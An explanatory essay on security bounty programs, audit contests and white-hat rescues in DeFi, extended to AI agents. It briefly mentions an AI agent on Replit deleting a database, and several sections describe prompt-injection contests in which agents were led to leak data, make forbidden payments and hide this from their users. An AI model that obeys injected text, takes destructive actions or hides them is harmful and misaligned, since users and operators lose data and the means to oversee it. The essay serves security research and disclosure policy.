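In May 2026 Code4rena announced that it was shutting down. It planned to end the service late in the second quarter and complete existing contests and bounties, according to bitbank's Japanese news item *Web3監査大手Code4rena、サービス終了発表*. Immunefi, a bug bounty platform, agreed to take on its bounty customers. Immunefi's statement, quoted in AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’* (2026), mentions "Code4rena's decision to wind down operations" but gives no reason for it. AMBCrypto asks why the platform closed and then discusses the year's many thefts. TodayOnChain's *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision* also notes that DeFi was going through a difficult period. Neither article reports that Code4rena blamed the thefts, and it isn't clear why more thefts would reduce demand for security reviews.

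Code4rena seems to have been short of sponsors. A version of its website that seems to date from early 2025 counted 455 completed audits and 10,409 registered wardens. API Evangelist's *Code4rena*, a third-party profile, gives closing totals of 512 audits and 16,600 researchers. If the dating is right, the platform completed only about 57 audits in a little over a year, around half its 2023 total, while thousands more people signed up to compete. Waiving the fee would also be consistent with a shortage, since a platform with plenty of paying customers has little reason to work for free.

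AI may have contributed, though this is also a guess. Code4rena had started running V12, Zellic's AI auditor, on all contest code. It shared V12's findings, usually in the first two days, and paid nothing to wardens who reported the same flaws. Zellic said this would deter AI-written spam and encourage better submissions. But a sponsor could also reasonably wonder whether to try an AI auditor before funding a contest.

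Audit contests have continued without Code4rena. Immunefi (2026) ran one in April and May for an upgrade to the blockchain Base, with up to $250,000 in rewards. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm took 120 examples from Code4rena's published reports to build EVMBench, a test of how well AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts. The test would have been much harder to build if Code4rena had kept its findings private. According to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'*, the developers reported in February that AI could exploit 72% of the flaws but detect only about 45%. BlockSec's researchers retested the agents and thought those results might be too optimistic.

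### Attack contests for AI agents

People already hold public contests to attack AI agents. In one of the largest, held in spring 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 agents in 44 simulated deployments (Zou, Lin et al., *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). Entrants tried to make an agent break a stated policy, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of these (about 3%) succeeded.

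Even a low success rate is a serious risk when attackers can easily make many attempts. The organizers collected strong attacks into a benchmark and tested 19 models on it. Nearly all the agents violated most of the policies within 10 to 100 tries. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, reports on a later contest that covered only prompt injection, for example through an email or a code repository. Entrants had to get the agent to do something harmful and to give its user a final answer that showed no sign of it. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times, again about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which newer models have since replaced.

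Like code contests, both events had prizes, rules and many participants. But the gap between 60,000 successes in about a month and 1,607 High-severity flaws in Code4rena's whole history suggests that a success in one kind of contest is not equivalent to a flaw in the other.

Much of the difference comes from duplicates. A Code4rena judge can group reports that a single fix would stop. That test rarely settles whether two differently worded prompt injections are the same finding, because a model usually has no faulty line to fix. In the 2026 contest, some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. If a judge counted every successful message as a new finding, entrants would earn money by rewording old attacks. Counting them all as one finding, "the model obeys text it should only read", would trigger the duplicate discount and reduce everyone's payment to almost nothing. Organizers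 can instead pay for the number of scenarios or models that someone breaks, which is a sensible way to run a competition but doesn't produce a list of separate flaws to fix.

The scope of an agent contest is easier to handle. A smart contract's code stays the same throughout a contest, and wardens normally read the same code that will hold the money. An agent's operator, however, may change its model, instructions, tools, permissions or filters at any time. Organizers can freeze all of these in a simulation, but a company whose agent has different tools or permissions from the simulated one can't assume that the results apply to it.

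Attacks on agents are also harder to judge because their results can vary between runs. A warden's demonstration program should give the same result whenever the judge runs it, but an agent may resist an attack nine times and give in on the tenth. A fair contest therefore needs rules for how many tries an entrant gets and how often an attack must work. If the simulation records every tool the agent uses, a judge can easily see whether it sent the forbidden email, though deciding whether its final answer concealed the attack takes more judgment.

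The biggest difference for disclosure is what organizers can publish after the contest. Code4rena could usually publish everything because the sponsor had a definite repair to make first, even if nobody forced it to. A model's developer can lower the risk but has no such repair, so the organizers of the 2026 contest published less. They released the test environment, which lets outside researchers repeat the exercise, but only a small sample of the attacks that entrants had found. The sample was 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, a model with downloadable weights, but on none of the closed models. The attacks on each closed model went to its developer, and the full collection went to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

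A contest like Code4rena's would probably suit the ordinary software around an agent better than the model inside it. Suppose a company's email agent can forward private files without asking its user. A researcher could demonstrate this on a frozen copy, the judge could merge all reports of problems that the same approval step would prevent, and the company could add that step and pay someone to test it. The public could then read the reports with fairly little risk. Attack contests on the model itself measure how often a particular system fails under pressure. A buyer could use the results to choose between models, but they don't give the developer a short list of repairs like the one a sponsor gets from a code contest.

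## How are bug bounties priced, and what would set the price of an agent flaw?

Unlike an audit contest, a bug bounty usually has no closing date and no shared prize pool, so the owner must decide in advance what a single flaw is worth. DeFi teams usually start from how much money a thief could steal. Companies that make AI agents rarely have such a figure, so they base their prices on rougher measures.

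### From report to payment

Immunefi hosts bug bounties for hundreds of crypto projects. Immunefi's *Immutable* (2025), the bounty terms for the blockchain gaming company Immutable, shows how one works.

A researcher first checks the scope. Immutable covers a set of smart contracts but also accepts reports of High and Critical flaws in other contracts, a policy known as "primacy of impact". Researchers must test on a private copy of the blockchain and may not try to deceive staff or customers.

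Severity depends mainly on what an attacker could do. On Immunefi's recommended four-level scale, stealing deposits or freezing them permanently is Critical, and freezing them temporarily is High. Harassing users for no profit is Medium. Causing a contract to fail to deliver promised returns is Low if no one loses money. The level may drop if the attack needs special privileges or unusual behavior from the victim.

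The researcher then submits a report with a working demonstration, which Immutable requires at every level. Immunefi's staff check whether the report is valid and how serious the flaw is. If the report qualifies, an outside company verifies the researcher's identity and Immutable pays in dollar-backed tokens. The researcher needs approval to publish anything, so a paid report may never become public.

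For a Critical flaw, Immutable pays 10% of the funds directly affected, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $1 million. It pays $5,000 to $20,000 for a High flaw and $1,000 for a Medium one. Immutable calculates the funds at risk from what the contract holds when the report arrives, which could tempt a researcher to delay reporting until more deposits come in. The minimum reduces this temptation. Waiting gains nothing while the funds at risk stay below $500,000, because 10% would still be less than the minimum. Above that, each extra $1 million adds $100,000 until the reward reaches its maximum.

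Another rule can cut the reward sharply. If a thief could repeat an attack many times but Immutable could pause or upgrade the contract, only the first attack counts toward the reward, because the team is expected to step in before the second. That requires somebody to notice in time, and the Drift theft took only 12 minutes.

### Where the 10% comes from

Immunefi's *A DeFi Security Standard* set out the rate in early 2021. It argued that a flaw is an asset whose value depends on how much money it exposes, not on how much work went into finding it. A thief who takes $10 million faces laundering fees, frozen funds and the risk of prison, so Immunefi thought even a criminal might prefer $1 million of clean money. It compared the reward to marine salvage, in which someone who voluntarily saves a ship in danger can claim a payment that reflects the value saved.

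Immunefi called 10% the start of an experiment and expected to adjust it. The figure was also a ceiling, so a project could advertise up to 10% and pay 1% if the circumstances justified it. Teams without enough cash could pay in newly created tokens, spread the payment over time, or ask depositors to approve a reward in advance.

The rule has since become a little firmer. To earn a badge on the platform, a project whose Critical rewards scale with the funds at risk must pay at least 10%, according to Immunefi. It must also set a minimum of $50,000 or a quarter of its maximum reward, whichever is lower. Projects that offer a flat sum are exempt. Immunefi's bounty on its own contracts pays 10% up to $50,000, with a minimum of $10,000. That minimum is slightly below the $12,500 the badge rules would require, although older programs could keep their badges for a while. Other projects don't promise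 a percentage. The *Bug Bounty Program* of ENS, a service that gives readable names to blockchain addresses, offers up to $250,000 for a Critical contract flaw and lets the ENS team decide the final amount.

In 2022, the largest bounty payout on record was $10 million, according to *Cutting Corners*, an anonymous Rekt News article. Wormhole, a service for moving assets between blockchains, paid it for one flaw. The article also lists several large offers. LayerZero, another cross-chain service, launched a $15 million program in 2023, and the lending protocol Euler raised its maximum bounty from $1 million to $7.5 million after losing $197 million. These offers should not be counted as payouts, because a team can advertise a bounty for years without paying it.

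Still, a team that opens a bounty should expect to pay for a serious flaw eventually. Immunefi found that 93.9% of programs open for at least five years had paid for at least one Critical flaw. This group must be small, since Immunefi's data ended in February 2026, so a program had to start by early 2021 to qualify.

### Can a bounty outbid a thief?

Suppose a flaw exposes $10 million. The finder can report it for $1 million, or steal the money with a 30% chance of keeping it and laundering costs of 20%. The expected value of the theft is:

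$10 million × 0.3 × 0.8 = $2.4 million

This is before any legal penalty. To match it, the team would have to pay 24% of the funds at risk. With the same laundering costs, a 10% bounty only matches theft if the chance of keeping the money is 12.5% or lower. A maximum reward makes the gap much wider for large protocols:

| Funds at risk | Bounty at 10%, up to $1 million | Thief's expected takings |
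|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $240,000 |
| $10 million | $1 million | $2.4 million |
| $100 million | $1 million | $24 million |

A bounty doesn't always need to match these averages, because most people would rather have a guaranteed $1 million than a 30% chance of $8 million. Consider a researcher with $100,000 in savings who values each doubling of her wealth equally. In the $10 million case, even if she had no scruples and no fear of prison, she would accept a guaranteed $274,000 or so instead of the gamble, so the $1 million bounty is more than enough.

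A protocol can easily offer too little, though. Cork offered a bounty of at most $100,000 and lost about $12 million in May 2025, according to Rekt News. On the same assumed odds, a thief could expect $2.88 million, nearly 29 times the bounty, and even the cautious researcher would want about $294,000. A bigger bounty might not have prevented the theft, since nobody knows whether the thief would have considered reporting the flaw at any price.

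Some thieves would turn down any bounty. A state-backed group like the one Drift blamed has little to fear from the police, can spread its risks over many thefts, and would struggle to pass an identity check. Other thieves may steal first and negotiate a reward afterward, which makes theft less risky.

Bounties probably do more good by persuading honest people to look for flaws. If a researcher thinks a month's work gives her a 2% chance of finding a Critical flaw, a $1 million reward makes the month worth $20,000 on average, while a $50,000 reward makes it worth $1,000. The reward only helps if she finds the flaw before a thief does, and paying her doesn't stop anyone else from finding it while the team prepares a fix.

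Large rewards might also tempt insiders to plant a flaw, or hide one they found during an audit, and have a friend report it. Immunefi replied that insiders can already steal the money, so a bounty adds little risk, and that projects should have several independent parties review their code. The first point is not fully convincing, because collecting a bounty through a friend is much safer than stealing from depositors and might attract people who would never risk the theft.

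### Arguments over payment

A researcher has to reveal the flaw before she knows how much she will be paid. Once the team understands it, the team can say it already knew about the flaw, that the flaw is less serious than she claims, or that it was never in scope. Immunefi rewrote its badge rules partly in response to researchers' complaints, and several of the rules limit these excuses.

A team can reject a report of a known flaw only if it had already disclosed the flaw, publicly or in a report filed with Immunefi. Otherwise, it owes the full reward. Teams must also sign terms that make the bounty a contract, and publish how much they have paid and how long they take to resolve reports. Some programs also offer arbitration, including the one Immunefi runs for its own contracts (Immunefi, 2020).

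Severity is harder to settle because it often depends on how likely an attack is in practice. A team may argue that it could have stopped the theft with a countermeasure. Under the standards that apply to Immutable, the team can't lower the severity by citing a countermeasure that would be infeasible or require unconventional action, but what counts as unconventional is still open to argument.

Narrow scope has attracted some of the harshest criticism. Rekt News argues that teams set arbitrary limits on which code is in scope and hope attackers will respect them, and reports that the exploited parts of Cork were outside the scope of its audits. Immunefi's policy of putting impact first directly addresses this problem, but its badge requires the policy only for the worst outcomes, such as direct theft and insolvency.

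Many exclusions concern people rather than code. Immunefi's default list excludes phishing, leaked keys and attacks that need privileged access, so it would not have covered the deception at Drift. Cantina's *Bounty severity classification* excludes mistakes by administrators, which might have ruled out Moonwell's misconfigured price feed. Some of these exclusions make sense, because paying strangers to phish employees would itself cause plenty of harm. But they also make a large bounty weak evidence that a protocol is safe from some of the most expensive kinds of theft.

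### The flood of AI-assisted reports

AI has made it easy to write a plausible bug report, but someone still has to check each one. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, confirmed more than 15% of bounty reports before AI-written reports flooded in and less than 5% by 2025, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026). They went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than 20.

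The share of valid reports can fall even if researchers find as many flaws as before. If the number of reports tripled while the valid share fell from 15% to 5%, the number of valid reports would stay the same. AI also seems to be finding many more flaws. The last two versions of the Chrome browser in TechSpot's count fixed over 1,000 flaws, more than the previous 23 combined.

Apple responded by limiting how many reports a researcher may have open. Anyone who reaches the limit must wait 30 days, though they can ask for a higher limit. Bynario, a seven-person security firm, had reported eight exploits to Apple the year before and had now used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks. It tried to report five of them, but Apple's system initially blocked the reports. One was a genuine flaw in macOS that might have sold for up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple later contacted the firm,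 but its limit on the number of reports had delayed the kind of report that a bounty is supposed to attract.

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, sorts researchers by their record instead. GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) sets the payment for a Critical flaw at $10,000 in its public program and $30,000 or more in a private one, starting July 27, 2026. Researchers can enter the private program with one Critical finding, two High, four Medium or seven Low. Newcomers get up to four submissions to establish a record. GitHub's *Raising the bar* also welcomes AI-assisted research if a person has checked the result and can demonstrate real harm. Small improvements now earn merchandise instead of money.

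Ethereum's *Bug bounty* page offers up to $1 million and asks researchers to allow up to a week for a reply because of AI submissions. Crypto programs may be better able than most to cope, because many already required a working demonstration that a reviewer can run on a copy of the blockchain. If the flaw is imaginary, the demonstration won't move any money on that copy, however convincing the written report is.

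The flood may also change what flaws are worth. Kara Sprague is chief executive of HackerOne, which hosts bounties for many companies, so she has an interest in the business doing well. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), she says researchers' payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. She expects routine flaws to pay less as automated tools find them more easily.

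That makes sense for a company that can run the same tools itself, but it conflicts with Immunefi's reasoning that the reward should depend on the possible loss, not the finder's effort. If a cheap AI model can find a flaw, a thief probably can too, which makes the flaw more urgent to fix. Cutting the reward is therefore safe only if the company finds and repairs the easy flaws first.

### What AI companies pay for

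OpenAI has two programs, and the difference matters to anyone who finds a flaw in an agent. Its security program covers conventional software flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and Codex now earn up to $30,000. Exceptional ones earn up to $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. On average, OpenAI more than quadrupled the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium to critical flaws.

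OpenAI's separate *Safety Bug Bounty* covers problems that don't meet the usual definition of a security flaw. These include third-party prompt injection that makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The program also accepts reports that OpenAI's agents perform forbidden actions on the company's own website at scale, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. SecurityBrief UK lists two further areas, the exposure of proprietary information and the integrity of accounts and the platform.

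The top reward there is much smaller. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts it at $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem with clear recommendations. OpenAI may move a report from one program to the other, so reports of two attacks that leak the same mailbox could earn very different rewards, even though the harm to the victim is the same. The reward would depend on whether the cause was a faulty permission check or a model that followed instructions in a stranger's email.

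The program excludes jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model into producing something it should refuse, according to Gend's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, a technology vendor's guide. This is reasonable for a bounty on agents, because a jailbreak usually involves only the user's own session, whereas an agent exploit makes the agent act against its user.

OpenAI also requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time. Reviewers need some threshold because results vary between runs, but this one excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage. Suppose a malicious email takes over an agent 3% of the time, roughly the success rate in the public attack contests. An attacker who sent it to 100 people's agents would have about a 95% chance of taking over at least one, assuming the attempts were independent. Borderline attacks would also cause disputes. If an attack truly works half the time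 and a reviewer tries it ten times, it will succeed fewer than five times in about 38% of tests.

GitHub, by contrast, generally won't pay for prompt injection through content that the user chose to provide, because it holds users responsible for what they show an AI tool. It does want reports of attacks that get past a real security control without requiring the user to trust malicious content.

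Under that rule, the recruiter whose AI tool put a flan recipe in an email would probably be held responsible for pointing the tool at a stranger's profile. OpenAI might reject the same report because a recipe does no harm. GitHub's position is understandable, because it hosts more than 600 million code repositories and can't vouch for them all. But people use agents so that they don't have to read everything themselves, and a user who must inspect each page for hidden instructions loses much of that benefit. The rule is also hard to apply to an agent that opens incoming mail unprompted, since the user never chose the message.

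### Pricing what an agent can reach

When the funds at risk can't be measured, the most promising alternative is to price a flaw by the access an attacker gains. Crypto platforms already do a version of this for ordinary websites, where there may be no contract balance to measure. For websites, Immunefi rates stealing database passwords or acting for other users without their involvement as Critical. It rates disclosing confidential details such as home addresses as High, and changing harmless account settings as Medium or Low. Most of these categories would suit agents quite well. For example, a flaw that lets a stranger direct an agent to trade from someone's account would be Critical, whatever text the stranger used.

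Access doesn't measure how many people a flaw affects or how often an attack succeeds. A company could try to estimate the total loss and pay a share of it, as DeFi teams do. Suppose 50,000 people use an email agent, an attack works on 10% of them, and each victim loses $200. The expected loss is $1 million, and a 10% reward would be $100,000. If the average loss is $20 instead, the reward falls to $10,000. Nobody can look up the right figure on a ledger, and the researcher has an incentive to guess high while the company has one to guess low.

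The company that pays the bounty may not know what is at stake either. A model's developer often sells to businesses that connect it to their own files, payment systems and customer records, and each business decides what the agent may do. The same weakness could therefore do much more harm at one business than at another. A researcher who tests the agent on her own account doesn't see what those businesses have connected it to or what they allow it to do.

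A company could avoid most of the guesswork by setting a fixed price for each kind of access. It could publish one rate for making an agent reveal private data, a higher one for making it send messages or change records, and the highest for making it spend money or run code. It could raise the rate if the attack needs no action from the user, and pay a reduced rate for attacks that work only occasionally instead of rejecting them. Under this system, the company would pay the private-data rate for the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, even without a documented victim.

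## When may a white hat act without asking first?

A bug bounty only works if the researcher has time to send a report and wait for an answer. Once a theft has started, she may have only minutes, and some white hats respond by taking the money themselves before the thief can. A DeFi protocol can authorize this in advance, but only for emergencies, and a prosecutor could still bring charges.

### Getting there before the thief

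On many blockchains, a transaction waits briefly in a public queue before it enters a block. A white hat who spots a theft in the queue can submit a competing transaction for the same money and pay a higher fee to go first. Security Alliance (SEAL), a nonprofit that coordinates white hats, points out that the rescuer has to exploit the same flaw as the thief. A court could treat that as unauthorized access or computer fraud, and holding the money afterward as unlawful possession. On the ledger, a rescue looks much like a theft until the money comes back, and some self-described white hats have kept part of it.

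White hats were already acting without asking first in 2016. During the attack on The DAO, they used the same weakness to move ether that the attacker had not yet taken. Nobody had agreed beforehand where that ether should go, and investors could reclaim it only after the hard fork. Some remained even then, and in January 2026 a revived DAO organization pledged more than 75,000 leftover ether to security work, according to *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (Harrison, 2026).

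Bots later did much of the rescue work. In July 2023, the faulty Vyper compiler left pools on the exchange Curve open to theft. An independent bot operator took $5.4 million from one pool before the attacker could and returned it the same day, according to OpenZeppelin. In August 2024, other bot operators took about $14 million from Ronin, a service for moving assets between blockchains, before an attacker could. OpenZeppelin counts that money as recovered and says Ronin paused within 40 minutes of the first suspicious transaction.

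White's *Magic Eden users lose NFTs and $1.8 million in wETH* describes a rescue of digital collectibles, or NFTs, in September 2026. Magic Eden had closed the affected marketplace earlier that year, but permissions that users had once given to an old payment processor still worked. Thieves used them to take NFTs and about $1.78 million in a form of ether. A researcher called 0xQuit led the rescue, which took control of 23,155 NFTs that he valued at more than $5.7 million. He promised to return them once the owners had revoked the old permissions, since a thief could otherwise take them again. White does not report whether 0xQuit returned them.

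Rescues are small compared with thefts. Security Alliance's *Whitehat Rescues* lists 24 between April 2022 and November 2025, worth $77.7 million in total, while the Drift theft alone took about $285 million. The rescue at Nomad, a cross-chain service, accounts for $33 million of that total, and more than half of the rescues saved less than $1 million each. Three rescuers carried out 18 of the 24. The list omits the Ronin rescue, and its values, such as $7 million for the Curve rescue, are rough.

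### The Safe Harbor agreement

Security Alliance wrote its Safe Harbor agreement to remove some of the legal risk. *SEAL Whitehat Safe Harbor* traces the idea to the Nomad hack, where thieves drained more than $190 million over several hours while white hats "stood by" for lack of legal protection. Some white hats did act, since Security Alliance's own list credits several of them with saving $33 million there, but the legal risk may well have kept others out.

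The Security Alliance's *Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement & Related Materials* (2023) lets a protocol make a standing public offer to white hats. Any white hat who follows the published terms during an attack becomes a party to the agreement without signing anything. The agreement calls for consent from three groups. Holders of the protocol's voting tokens approve it in a vote, the security team signs a contract, and users accept it through the terms of service of most websites that connect them to the protocol. Users' consent matters because the money is theirs. A token vote may not bind everybody, so the agreement includes fallback readings, the weakest of which binds only those who voted yes or otherwise consented.

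The permission applies when a theft is under way or highly likely to begin imminently, and the white hat is confident that an ordinary bounty report wouldn't protect the funds. The plain-English summary is stricter and requires that somebody else has already triggered the attack. The full text prevails if the two conflict, but a cautious rescuer would probably wait until the attack has started. Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor for Whitehats* is stricter still. It advises that if a human has time to understand the hack, it probably isn't active, and the white hat should call for help instead. Taken literally, this advice leaves most rescues to bots. If a bot copies a theft automatically, its owner can also qualify by returning the money after discovering what happened.

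Rescued money must go to a recovery address that the protocol chose in advance, so nobody has to work out during an attack who speaks for the team. The 2023 text requires a prompt transfer, with an explanation if it takes more than six hours, and sets a firm 72-hour limit only for bots. Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor* page now gives 72 hours as the general limit.

The default reward is 10% of the money recovered, after deducting reasonable expenses. A white hat who recovers $5 million and spends $100,000 on fees would earn $490,000. Protocols can cap the reward, and the terms in ENS's *Adopt The SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement* would limit hers to $250,000. ENS also pays at most $250,000 for a bug report, in line with Security Alliance's advice to keep the rescue cap no higher than the bounty. If a rescue could pay more than a report, someone who had found a flaw might attack from one account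 and "rescue" the money from another. The agreement excludes anyone who does this, but the protocol would have to catch them.

The protocol and its users give up their legal claims against the white hat only if the rescue succeeds, so someone who tries in good faith and loses the money could still face a lawsuit. The agreement also doesn't protect a rescuer who is negligent or under sanctions, and it can't stop a government from prosecuting. The rescuer must not knowingly or negligently break any applicable law, which is particularly awkward because her main legal worry is whether the rescue itself breaks the law. The protocol's consent should help, because computer crime laws often depend on whether access was authorized. If a protocol sues anyway, a legal defense fund can help eligible researchers with their fees.

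Adopting the agreement seems riskier than protocols are told. Security Alliance says that adoption carries "little to no risk", since the worst outcome is the theft that would have happened anyway. But a clumsy rescuer could lose money the thief would not have taken, and the agreement's summary includes a warning to white hats about irreversible consequences.

### Adoption, and one test

Security Alliance now counts 33 protocols as adopters, with more than $60 billion in assets between them, up from $7 billion at the agreement's first anniversary. It describes these assets as "protected", but the figure is the adopters' total assets and doesn't measure how much anyone has rescued.

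The Balancer theft provides the best public evidence of Safe Harbor in use. Balancer had adopted the agreement before the attack, and Xeonus and 0xDanko applied its terms in their plan for distributing the rescued money. Six outside rescuers had returned $3.86 million. Three of them qualified for rewards totaling about $381,000, payable in the tokens they had rescued. The other three had returned about $49,000 but gave up their rewards by not identifying themselves. They may also have given up the legal protection, because Balancer's terms required rescuers to give their full legal names.

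Balancer rescued a further $4.1 million with Certora. That rescue didn't qualify because Certora already worked for Balancer and the agreement is meant to attract outsiders. It's unclear whether the outsiders were paid, because an online vote tracker marks the plan "Failed" but shows no votes against it.

White hats acting under Safe Harbor returned about 3% of the $121.1 million in Balancer's final count. Some of them might have returned the funds even without Safe Harbor. The three who declined their rewards evidently weren't motivated by money, although those rewards totaled only $4,900.

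### Calling SEAL 911

White hats and victims who do have time to ask can contact SEAL 911, a free emergency line that Security Alliance runs at all hours. A caller messages a bot on the chat app Telegram, which connects them to volunteer security specialists. Security Alliance's *SEAL 911* page lists about 30 of them, many by first name or pseudonym. One is 0xc0ffeebabe, who carried out the Curve rescue and nine other rescues on Security Alliance's list. Harrison describes Security Alliance as a formal version of the improvised war rooms that people used to assemble for each theft.

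Most calls to SEAL don't lead to a war room. It handled more than 1,800 tickets in 2025 and ran 125 war rooms, according to *Crypto exploit triage group SEAL sees uptick in tickets in 2025*, a summary of a story in The Block. Leaked private keys were the most common problem. A caller whose key has leaked may need help moving the remaining money or tracing what was stolen, even if no contract flaw was involved.

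The workload seems to have grown since. The weekly updates in Security Alliance's *Intel* series record between 60 and 99 incidents a week from mid-October to November 24, 2026, or 463 over six updates, compared with an average of about 35 tickets a week in 2025. The two counts may not be comparable, because the weekly figures don't separate calls to the emergency line from incidents that SEAL learned about in other ways. SEAL also claims on the line's page that more than $75 million has been rescued, but it gives no breakdown, so outsiders can't check how much the responders contributed.

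### Permission to test an AI agent

AI researchers usually face the legal question earlier, when they want to look for a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes research safe harbors that would cover tests of a company's own models and products. These would also help people whose findings don't fit a bounty, who would need legal protection even if they weren't paid.

GitHub has a safe harbor of this kind for its bug bounty, which accepts some reports about AI tools. It says it doesn't want researchers to fear legal consequences for good-faith attempts to follow its policy, but warns that it "cannot bind any third party" and asks researchers to check first if in doubt. GitHub may share details that don't identify the researcher with an affected third party, but only after notifying the researcher and obtaining a commitment from the third party.

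A company that promises not to sue a researcher can give up only its own claims. That limit matters more for agents than for most software, because agents often work by using other people's systems. Suppose a shop's AI assistant runs on one company's model, reads mail through a second company's service and makes payments through a third. A researcher emails the shop a planted instruction to see whether the assistant will forward an invoice. The model's developer can promise not to sue her, but that promise doesn't bind the shop, the mail provider, the payment company or the customer named on the invoice. OpenAI's safety bounty, which invites reports of this kind of prompt injection, has the same limit.

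A researcher can avoid most of the problem by using her own accounts at both ends, or by entering a contest in which the organizers control every simulated system, but then she won't learn what the shop has actually allowed its assistant to do. A partial solution, borrowed from Safe Harbor, is to collect consent through terms of service. A developer could ask its business customers to accept a narrow set of tests, for example ones that use dummy records and must stop after the first success. The customers' suppliers wouldn't be covered unless they also agreed.

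### When there is nothing to move to safety

The rescues themselves are much harder to adapt to AI agents. A white hat can keep a token from a thief by taking it first, because only one address can hold it at a time. If a hijacked agent is leaking somebody's mailbox, copying the mail to a safe place doesn't remove the thief's copy. When the agent on Replit deleted a database, an outsider had nothing to move to safety.

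An outsider usually can't stop the agent either, though its operator can revoke its passwords or shut it down. The outsider could plant a counter-instruction in something the agent reads, but that would be another prompt injection against a system she doesn't own. Such injections succeeded only about 3% of the time in the public contests, and a failed one might make the agent do something worse. An agent that controls a crypto wallet is an exception, because a flaw that let a thief direct its payments might also let a white hat move the money first.

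Operators could instead give others a way to challenge an action before it becomes final. OpenZeppelin describes an attack in August 2022 on Rainbow Bridge, another cross-chain service, in which the attacker submitted a fraudulent block. An automated watchdog challenged the block within 31 seconds, the bridge reversed it, and no user lost money. The watchdog did not have to take custody of any funds. An agent's operator could similarly delay large payments or mass deletions for a few minutes so that a bank or a monitoring company could block them.

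An emergency contact is simpler and doesn't require a movable asset or any outside control over the agent, but whoever answers must be able to switch the agent off. Xiao and colleagues had no one to contact about one of the flaws they found. Someone who notices a problem with an agent may not know whose it is, because she has seen only a strange email or a burst of requests to her website. A shared line like SEAL 911 could find out for her if its responders had contacts at the main model developers, cloud hosts and payment companies.

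The responders would also have to check the callers. Security Alliance has warned of fake white hats who send malicious exploit demonstrations to protocols on Solana. A hotline for agents would attract similar tricks, including false alarms meant to shut down a competitor's service. If an AI agent sorted the reports, an attacker could put a prompt injection in one.

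## What does bargaining with an attacker achieve?

Once a thief has the money, the victim can call the police, ask token issuers and exchanges to freeze what they can, or ask the thief to return it. DeFi teams often do all three at once, and they usually approach the thief in public. The team attaches a message to a small blockchain transaction, because the thief's address is the only contact detail it has. It offers to let the thief keep about 10% and to treat the return of the rest as a white-hat rescue. It also sets a deadline of a day or two and threatens prosecution. The thief then either sends money or goes quiet. Unlike a bounty or a Safe Harbor agreement, which fixes the reward in advance, this negotiation starts when the thief already holds the money.

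Chainflip, the swap service whose signing key leaked in November 2026, made its attacker a typical offer. According to *Chainflip Hack* (Stone, 2026), it told the attacker to "keep 10% as a bounty and return 90%" within about two days, and in exchange it would withdraw its complaints to law enforcement. It also said it had information that could identify the attacker. The deadline passed on November 23 with no return announced.

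Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), published the same day, suggests that the offer may have come too late. The attacker took about $12.6 million in total. Nearly everything stolen on Ethereum had gone into a mixer within nine minutes of the theft there, and the team didn't raise the alarm for another 22 minutes. Chainflip had initially withheld how the key leaked, but the report gives a first explanation. The attacker apparently used a flaw in a third-party networking library to copy pieces of the key from operators' machines. On November 27, Chainflip was still working out which users had lost money and how much, according to EconoTimes' *Chainflip Quantifies $12.6 Million Vault Theft, Treatment Terms Unpublished* (2026).

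### Liquid Network, September 2026

The best-documented negotiation concerned Liquid, a Bitcoin-linked blockchain that exchanges use to move bitcoin quickly. Users lock bitcoin in a shared wallet and receive the same amount of a token called L-BTC. Fifteen companies guard the wallet, and 11 of them must sign each payment. Liquid is more centralized than most DeFi, but it faced the same problem when its wallet was emptied.

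On September 6, somebody used a flaw in Liquid's software to create about 4,000 L-BTC with no bitcoin behind them, then exchanged them for real bitcoin worth about $320 million. Narula (2026) explains in *liquid hack* that nobody had stolen a key. The withdrawal passed the signers' usual checks. SideSwap, the service that handled the withdrawal, later acknowledged that it should have had checks on the size and speed of withdrawals.

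Bitquery's *Liquid Network hack* records the messages that followed. Four hours after the payout, at 18:30 UTC, the hackers wrote "we are whitehats. contact us on chain". Blockstream, the company that developed Liquid, replied with an email address, but the hackers kept writing on the blockchain. At 02:20 they asked whether they could send "most" of the money back. Blockstream answered "Yes, thank you." Neither side said publicly how much "most" was.

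The hackers then added the condition that Blockstream fix the flaw on every machine before they returned anything. This was sensible, because anyone else who knew about the flaw could have stolen the returned coins. Blockstream announced in the morning that it had patched the machines that handled withdrawals.

Meanwhile, an impostor posted a reply asking the hackers to send 3,900 BTC to a different address and offering them 98 BTC as a reward. A second fake message followed a few hours later. Blockstream had signed its real messages with a published key, so the hackers could tell them from the fakes. The hackers also asked Blockstream to confirm the return address. Both sides then began encrypting much of what they wrote.

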